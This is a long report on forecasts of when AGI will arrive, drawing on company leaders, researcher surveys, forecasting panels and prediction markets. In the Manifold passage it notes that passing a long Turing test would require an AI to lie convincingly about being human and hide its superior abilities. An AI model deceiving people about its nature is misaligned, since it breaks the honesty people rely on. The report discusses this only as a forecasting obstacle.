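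Paul Christiano's forecast is the most alarming. He runs the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously led safety work at the US government's AI institute. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), speaking for himself, he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year, unless developers slow down. In 2023 he had given Patel a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030. The two forecasts concern different capabilities, but both are far beyond AGI, so he has clearly shortened his timeline a great deal.

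Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts on 14 January 2026 for that year's progress in software engineering. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that they felt "much too conservative". In November she said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for much more and much better evidence.

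The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, changed his own mind too. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His argument goes like this:

1. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from a high-school mathematics competition. By autumn 2026 it was solving problems that had defeated leading mathematicians for decades.
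2. It improved so fast partly because a computer can check whether a proof is right, and partly because AI is very persistent and can combine ideas from many fields.
3. AI research is similar. A laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can run an experiment to find out. It doesn't need a beautiful new theory.
4. AI will therefore soon match the best human researchers at improving AI, which will squeeze many years of progress into one.

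Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI did all this without those abilities. This is a good answer for AI research, but it leaves a gap between step 4 and his conclusion about *every* field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, concentrates on that gap. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so its study gives no reason to doubt that progress in other fields will depend on slowly collecting real-world data. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers are getting faster results partly because they have more computing power for experiments.

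Patel has not concluded that existing systems are close to AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that the models lack basic learning abilities, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. His opinion of today's AI has changed less than his opinion of how quickly it could produce better systems.

Nearly all of these people were reacting to the same report, so their revisions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. METR's estimate is also imprecise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the researchers would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. He agrees with the direction of the revisions, but he thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, and he worries that some now treat superintelligence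 in 2027 as the default. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) found that even among people who work on AI safety, the usual view is that the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

The disagreement has narrowed, though. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a late-November debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil is one of the best-informed defenders of long timelines, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In 2024, it would have seemed extraordinary for him to give a one-in-five chance of something well beyond AGI within about two years.

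### What insiders know and what they gain

Company heads are worth listening to because they see models months before the public does and know how much their own researchers depend on them. Their recent short-range forecasts have also been fairly good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd says that expecting what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

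If the same correction applied to Hassabis, his forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035. It may not apply, because AGI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, whereas predictions about the next model mostly concern work already under way. Todd also isn't a neutral judge, since his own forecasts were among those he scored as too slow, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

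An equally good reason to be suspicious is that a company spending vast sums to build AGI would struggle to raise money if its head said 2045. Huang also has a financial interest, since his company sells the chips. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report, and The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) notes that investors were buying into a technology whose creators warn that it could end humanity. These incentives matter even if nobody is lying. The heads of these companies would be an optimistic group even with no money at stake, because people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to start an AGI company than people who think it is 50 years away.

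Some insiders now want to slow down. Christiano wants a pause in the search for better AI methods until companies can control and secure their systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the industry needed to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it, and a company can call for restraint without giving up revenue. It is probably unfair to suspect Christiano of this, since his main job is at a non-profit and he could have kept quiet. People can also have non-financial motives for sounding urgent. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously.

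Incentives better explain why company heads give early dates than why those dates change. Google wanted investors in January 2026 just as much as in October, yet Hassabis's forecast changed a great deal between those months. He had also given up the daily running of DeepMind in August to become Alphabet's chief scientist, which if anything weakened his commercial incentive. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that it would be wrong to dismiss talk of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, since many well-informed people take it seriously. But he separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale, and a forecast of 2028 is mostly about speed.

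The evidence that would help most is available only to insiders. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying it could help competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building, and critics doubt that it can act as a proper check on the company. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply.

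### The record of earlier predictions

Leading scientists have been wrong before about when machines would match human abilities, and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many of the famous cases. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he maintained that it had misquoted him. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

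A collection of only incorrect predictions cannot show how often predictions fail. Some of its entries are also less wrong than they look. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. That left up to a 50% chance of no such machine, so one outcome can't show that he was mistaken. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This did happen, though it took 39 years.

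Before Stuart Armstrong organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, he and Kaj Sotala had studied AI forecasts more systematically. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, taken from a larger collection going back to 1950. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and both resembled predictions that had already failed. A date about 20 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to be exciting and far enough away that they may have retired by then.

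Today's company heads don't fit the pattern of placing AGI 20 years away very well, since that would now mean 2046. A better reason to doubt a forecast is that its date stays the same distance from the present. Legg's date of 2028 was 17 years away in 2011 and is now about two years away. Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. By January 2026 he had moved the first date to 2026 or 2027 and the second to 2030 or 2031. He had not changed either criterion, so his forecast still put AGI about a year away.

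The failure of every earlier predicted date doesn't show that AGI won't arrive by 2029. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so every predicted date that passes before then will be wrong, whether AGI is a day away or a century away. The failures do show that confident experts have said "soon" when AGI was not near, so an expert saying so now is fairly weak evidence, although this doesn't weaken whatever evidence the expert has.

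A rough calculation shows how much that evidence would have to achieve. Suppose someone knows only that researchers have worked on AI since 1956 and have gone 70 years without reaching AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, puts the chance of success within the next *k* years after *n* years of failure at

*k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1)

This gives a chance of 3 ÷ 74, or about 4%, for the three years from 2027 to 2029. Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions don't affect that figure. If recent progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2029 as in one where it doesn't, the chance rises to about 30%. For the chance to reach 50%, the progress would have to be about 24 times as likely. Simon had nothing like today's systems to point to in 1965, so we can't tell from his mistake whether they are evidence that strong.

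## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

In most large surveys since 2016, the year by which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance has fallen between 2042 and 2061. Researchers who think AGI is far off, and would never give an interview about it, are asked the same question as everyone else on a survey's list. Forecasts in the press are more selective, because company heads choose when to talk about AGI and reporters choose which of them to quote.

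### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has the longest series, with surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its "every task" milestone, will be feasible, whether or not anyone would actually use the machines. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 survey, which worked like this:

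1. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of five big AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) took part.
2. A random half of them answered *fixed-probability* questions: in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%? The other half answered *fixed-year* questions: what is the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?
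3. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers. It used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero today, climbs towards 100% and can have a long right tail.
4. It averaged the curves. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is person *i*'s chance that HLMI will be feasible within *t* years, the chance for a group of *n* people is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) ÷ *n*

The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

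This method is better suited to the 2040s than to 2029. The nearest year in the fixed-year questions was 2033, so half of the respondents did not estimate the probability for any year in the 2020s. The survey's figure for 2029 therefore depends partly on the shape of the gamma curve between zero in 2023 and their estimates for 2033.

Averaging also hides whether a small probability reflects broad agreement or the confidence of a few. If nine researchers out of ten see no chance of HLMI by 2029 and the tenth is certain of it, the average is 10%, the same as if all ten had said 10%. Real opinions are less extreme but still vary widely, and researchers may not realise how widely. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

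The two ways of asking give very different dates, even though the two groups of respondents should, on average, have believed the same thing. In 2023, the fixed-probability answers put the even chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the fixed-year answers put it 34 years away, in 2057. Earlier surveys had the same pattern. Perhaps a question about the next 40 years makes 40 years seem like a reasonable wait. Nobody has shown which version is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047.

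### What the four surveys found

The 2016 figures in this table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Those for the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). FAOL stands for full automation of labour, the "every occupation" milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Rough chance of HLMI by 2029 |
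|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 14% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 14% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 15% |

The 2022 survey reports a chance for 2029 directly. The estimates for 2016 and 2023 assume that the chance rises at a constant rate between the year it reaches 10% and the year it reaches 50%. Portfolio reports only the 50% years for the fourth survey, so the estimate for that survey assumes the 2023 curve, compressed so that the chance reaches 50% in 18 years instead of 24.

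The median forecast for HLMI came 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, but the estimated chance of HLMI by 2029 hardly changed. The 2016 respondents had placed almost 9% of their probability on the years up to 2024, and HLMI didn't arrive in those years. Ruling out those years and leaving the rest of the 2016 forecast unchanged would have given about a 6% chance of HLMI by 2029, as of the end of 2024. The researchers of 2024 gave more than twice that, so they had become considerably more optimistic about the near future even though the figure for 2029 was almost the same.

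The median forecast shifted most between 2022 and 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also expanded its list of publication venues from two to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less, which is harder to explain. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. These forecasts should have moved more if researchers had estimated the date of HLMI by thinking through what machines still couldn't do. ChatGPT seems to have changed their general impression of how far AI had to go.

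Another team's survey in late 2019 supports the view that little changed before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for this change to be statistically significant.

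### Every task or every occupation

Since jobs consist of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But surveyed researchers put FAOL later than HLMI by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Taken literally, the 2023 answers describe a bizarre future in which AI does everything better than people for several generations without taking over their jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, questions whether researchers really expect this. For much of that time, AI would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans. He suspects that respondents chose not to think about it very hard.

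The gap looks like a framing effect, a difference in answers that comes from the way a question is put. Grace and colleagues can't say for certain what causes it, but the two sets of questions do differ in several ways:

- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before they reach the FAOL question, people estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also have to name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go.
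- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may also answer when employers will *adopt* the machines, although the question asks only about feasibility.

The second difference could have a large effect, because somebody who has just thought about surgeons has concrete obstacles in mind, which might make the FAOL answers more careful. But thinking about a specific job doesn't help much if people misjudge which jobs are hard for machines, and the occupations they named as the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since improved very quickly.

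AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and recommends reporting a range instead of a median. In its analysis, researchers give a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Responses to the HLMI question alone gave a 50% chance by 2047.

The estimated probability for 2029 is low but depends on how the question is worded. The 2023 curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives about 14%. The curve for full automation of labor (FAOL) reaches 10% only in 2037, so its value for 2029 is probably around 4%. The difference could matter for policy, since a government might reasonably prepare for a 14% risk but ignore a 4% one.

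### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is much more specific, as it refers to 90th-percentile professionals and sets a limit on cost. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

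The survey asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts' median forecast of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the forecast probability of AGI by a given year by 0.8 gives a rough probability without that assumption.

| By | If the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 | Without that assumption |
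|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

A panel of three shows how far off the last column could be:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 8% |
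| Carla | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Dev | 70% | 90% | 63% |

The medians of the first two columns of figures are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of what the three believe about 2050 is 50%. Multiplying the medians of LEAP's real answers could produce a larger or smaller error, in either direction.

The institute didn't ask for a probability by 2029. If the chance builds up evenly from spring 2026 to 2039, it reaches about 7% by the end of 2029, or 5% without the assumption. On these estimates, the median expert on this panel is far more sceptical than Kokotajlo, who recently put the chance of something well beyond AGI before 2029 at more than 50%.

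Some of LEAP's questions have caused confusion because they ask about the panel's future opinions. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe a dispute over an earlier question about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute's report had presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of that scenario, but experts had been asked what share of the panel would choose it as the closest match to reality. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 77% would choose something else, none of them would think rapid progress was likely. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error.

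The AGI question is better because it asks for a probability, but only the probability that a majority will agree AGI exists. That agreement could come years after the system itself, or never if experts keep arguing about what counts. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's results also describes the bar as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Anyone who had that version in mind would have given a later date.

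The experts' answers about AI's wider impact seem slightly inconsistent with their AGI dates. They gave a mean chance of 35% that by 2040 AI will be at least as important as agriculture was, but a median chance of roughly 20% that AGI will arrive by 2039. They may think that AI can transform the world without meeting such a strict definition of AGI. The difference could also be a statistical effect, because a few very confident people can raise a mean more than a median.

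### Forecasts that events have already tested

LEAP's panel underestimated recent progress on at least one important measure. METR tests AI models on software tasks and reports their *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In April 2026 the record for an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how high it would be by the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That single result exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

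The experts' next forecast, an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, therefore looks very slow. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. If that took until 2030, each doubling would take about three years, but the record had just doubled in under three weeks. A single model is a poor guide to the long-run rate, and many panellists presumably answered before they saw the Mythos result. Even so, progress would have to slow drastically for the experts' date to be right.

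Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were even further off. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take until 2045 to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and until 2050 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI is already solving problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and if OpenAI's claim about a Millennium Prize problem holds up, the second date was about 24 years too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

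A model can improve on a benchmark much faster than it approaches AGI, so the panels' late benchmark forecasts don't necessarily mean that their AGI dates are decades too late as well. LEAP's forecasts already allow for this difference. The median expert expected eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI 20 years after that. An expert who now expects eight-hour tasks in 2027 could move the AGI date about three years earlier and keep the rest of the argument, because most of the predicted wait is for other things, such as competence in every other profession.

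Epoch AI's survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025 provides some evidence that predicting the next year's scores correctly doesn't show that someone is right about AGI. People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

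The reply has limits, because each time AI passes a test decades earlier than experts forecast, their estimates for the remaining problems become harder to trust. The mathematics forecasts are especially damaging to that trust because proving new theorems is a broader skill than passing a narrow exam, and many people expected AI to acquire it late.

### Why the surveys are later than the insiders

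The definitions explain part of the difference, because HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing, which most of the company heads' definitions leave out. But they can't explain all of it. LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, yet its median forecast is eight years later than the most recent one for HLMI.

The age of the data is a bigger problem for some surveys than for others. *Forecasting AI Progress* came out two and a half years after its answers were collected. The fourth AI Impacts survey was 21 months old when it was published, so the researchers, whose median was 2042, had seen none of the models of 2025 or 2026. Their median had moved five years earlier in the 14 months since the previous survey. At the same pace it would now be about 2034, but two surveys are very weak evidence of a trend, and LEAP's experts still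 gave 2050 in the spring of 2026 with much more recent information. Their answers predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which led several well-known forecasters to shorten their timelines.

The people who receive the surveys also differ from the people who run AI companies. AI Impacts sends its surveys to researchers who have published papers, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could improve itself explosively. This could be because company researchers have seen more, or because people who believe in explosive self-improvement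 go to work for AI companies, but we can't tell which from interviews with 25 people.

The response rate for the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A low rate distorts the result only if people with different views reply at different rates, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the team tries to prevent this. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the team sends reminders and pays people to take part. The team also found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a perfectly balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are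 optimistic about their field, which would make the forecast too early. Neither effect seems large enough to account for the gap between 2042 and 2029.

The respondents are experts in building AI, but few have any practice in forecasting, so they may not be very good at it. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. AI Impacts says that its surveys give rough estimates and that nobody should act on the exact numbers.

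### Whether current methods are enough

People who argue against a near date often cite a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is strong evidence that most of them doubted scaling, but the survey had no question about when AGI would arrive or how likely it was by any particular year. Someone who thinks AGI requires a new idea might expect it soon or much later. Hassabis, for example, thinks AI still lacks basic abilities, but he forecasts AGI for 2028 or 2029.

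Some researchers in a smaller survey combined these views. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of them thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. It also reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

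The Cybernews survey produced much earlier forecasts than AI Impacts or LEAP, with almost half of respondents placing AGI no later than October 2028. Its definition of AGI was less demanding, since a system had only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The answers were also only weeks old. But only 103 people responded, and those excited or worried about AI may have been more willing to fill in an online questionnaire. The survey also counted opinions instead of asking for probabilities, so a respondent who was 51% sure of AGI within two years counted the same as one who was certain.

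## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and forecasting teams

People can update their forecasts on a forecasting platform at any time, so the dates follow the news much more closely than those from surveys, which record what people thought on the day they answered. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey. Between July and 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI moved from August 2028 to September 2027, and the median for its harder AGI question moved from October 2032 to November 2030. Both changes came before METR published its November report on Anthropic.

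### How Metaculus produces a date

Each Metaculus forecaster draws a probability curve over future dates, and the platform combines the curves and reports the median. Metaculus is not a market, and its users don't stake money. About 1,800 people have answered each AGI question. AI Impacts notes that the platform does not weight all users' predictions equally. Recent forecasts count for more.

Metaculus scores its users and tracks their performance, which gives them a good reason to be careful about a question that ends in three months. That incentive is weaker for the weakly general AI question, which Metaculus says can stay open until 1 January 2200, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away would not expect to live to see their final score.

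### What each question requires

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copies the Metaculus criteria, both list the criteria for the harder question. They include a programming test as well as the robot, the exam questions and the long conversation. The last column of this table is a judgement, since nobody has tested a system on either question's full list of criteria under the rules.

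| Question | Requirement | Can today's systems do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the Loebner Silver kind | Perhaps; GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute test |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on Winograd puzzles | Almost certainly |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images | Almost certainly |
| Weakly general AI | Explore all of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Unclear |
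| General AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Unclear, and harder than the short test |
| General AI | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions | Probably not |
| General AI | Average 90% on exam questions from many fields | Almost certainly |
| General AI | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with one attempt at each | Very probably |

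People disagree about which part of the easier list is the obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, because this is the only item in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the video game and the rule that a single "unified" system must do everything. Under that rule, a developer can't just combine a chatbot with a separate game-playing program, and the system must be able to explain what it is doing.

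The video game may delay the date simply because AI companies have little to gain from it. A lab that wants to impress customers will publish results in programming or mathematics, not on a 1980s Atari game. However, instead of a full demonstration, Metaculus also accepts a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If there is no such statement, a small committee can decide.

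The exam and programming requirements in the harder question no longer matter much. The remaining obstacles are the robot and the long Turing test, so an AI could take over most office work without resolving the question.

### How the medians have moved

The figures for 2020 to 2023 in this table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, and the other later figures come from Metaculus' own pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

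| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

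In about three years, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved 24 years earlier. This may be partly because the first forecasts relied heavily on surveys. The question's introduction cited one survey in which half of researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and another with a range from 2040 to well past 2100. A newcomer in 2020 with no strong opinion could easily have settled on 2050.

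Then, between August 2025 and July 2026, the date moved 16 months later while AI models were improving quickly. Most of this shift was probably due to time passing. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about a third of it fell before 20 June 2026. Removing that third and scaling up the rest moves the median to about May 2029.

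The actual median on that day, according to Metaculus, was 23 June 2028. Assuming the forecasters were sure that no existing system already qualified, they had become almost a year more optimistic than their earlier forecast implied, even though the median date had moved later. AI's biggest gains were in programming and advanced mathematics, neither of which is on the list of skills. The forecasters might have become more optimistic still if those gains had been in the listed skills.

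Between February and October 2025, the median forecast for the harder question on Metaculus moved more than three years later, to June 2033. The same calculation suggests that the passage of time accounts for only about half of this shift, and that the forecasters also became more pessimistic. Many individual forecasters became more pessimistic too.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A median that drifts later every month can still be consistent with this rule. If AGI has a small chance of arriving each month, the forecast date will probably move slightly later, but the small chance that AGI arrives and the date jumps to the present can balance those delays.

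Between July and October 2026, the median moved earlier by almost a year on the easier question and by about two years on the harder one. Passing time can't make a median earlier, so this drop needs a different explanation. The harder question's median is still seven months later than in February 2025, when it was April 2030.

The middle half of the October forecast for weakly general AI runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, even though the first date was already a month in the past. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions. Others may think that an existing system meets the criteria but nobody has checked. The rules allow for this, because the answer is the date when developers first described the system publicly.

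The platform's AGI forecasts aren't entirely consistent, either. Metaculus forecasters also estimate how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and their median is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the harder AGI question. Adding medians is a rough method, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the gap suggests that the harder question's date depends a good deal on robotics and on whether anyone organises the tests.

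### Forecasts of a long Turing test

A separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, covers the kind of test that Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on. In February 2025, the median forecast was 4 December 2028. By October it was 10 May 2029, with 175 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033.

That range implies a chance of about 54% by the end of 2029. But Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance of a pass by the same date under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which are not obviously easier. A different and larger group answered that question, which probably explains some of the gap.

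Manifold's main AGI market, *AGI When?*, is about the same kind of test and has around 1,100 traders. They use a play currency called mana, which they can buy with real money but can't cash out, except as a donation to charity. The market's displayed date has moved dramatically:

- 2031 in April 2025, on Manifold;
- 2036 in March 2026, on Manifold;
- 2046 in May 2026, on Manifold.

This date is a mean, although the market's description says it is meant to find the median. When the page displayed 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for the years through 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year, so the mean depends on which year traders chose as the last option.

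The jump in the mean of *AGI When?* from 2036 to 2046 is hard to take seriously. In April 2026 another market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, gave a 29% chance. If *AGI When?* also put 29% on the years before 2029, its mean would be about 2043 at the latest, even with all the remaining probability on its last option. Traders might think an AI could be generally intelligent for years without passing the Turing test, but a few badly priced trades seem a more likely explanation.

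There is a decent argument for a gap between the two, though. To pass, an AI has to lie convincingly about being human for two hours, and companies train their models to be honest. It also has to hide anything it does much better than people. Some traders doubt that anyone will build such a system. If no one does, Kapor could win the bet even if he is wrong about what AI can do.

### Bets on an announcement

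A contract on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source that settles it. The rules appear in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contract. In late 2025, The Information reported similar bets on Polymarket, the other big exchange. These real-money markets therefore don't measure whether AGI exists. The table compares them with two Manifold markets, including *Will we get AGI before 2028?*.

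| Platform | What has to happen | Chance | When | Traders and volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 15% | April 2026 | – |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | 26% | April 2026 | – |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44% | April 2026 | – |
| Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | 11–15% | Late 2025 | – |
| Manifold | Someone creates and announces AGI before 2028 | 15% | May 2026 | 305 traders, 150,000 mana |
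| Manifold | Someone creates and announces AGI before 2029 | 29% | April 2026 | 249 traders, 94,000 mana |

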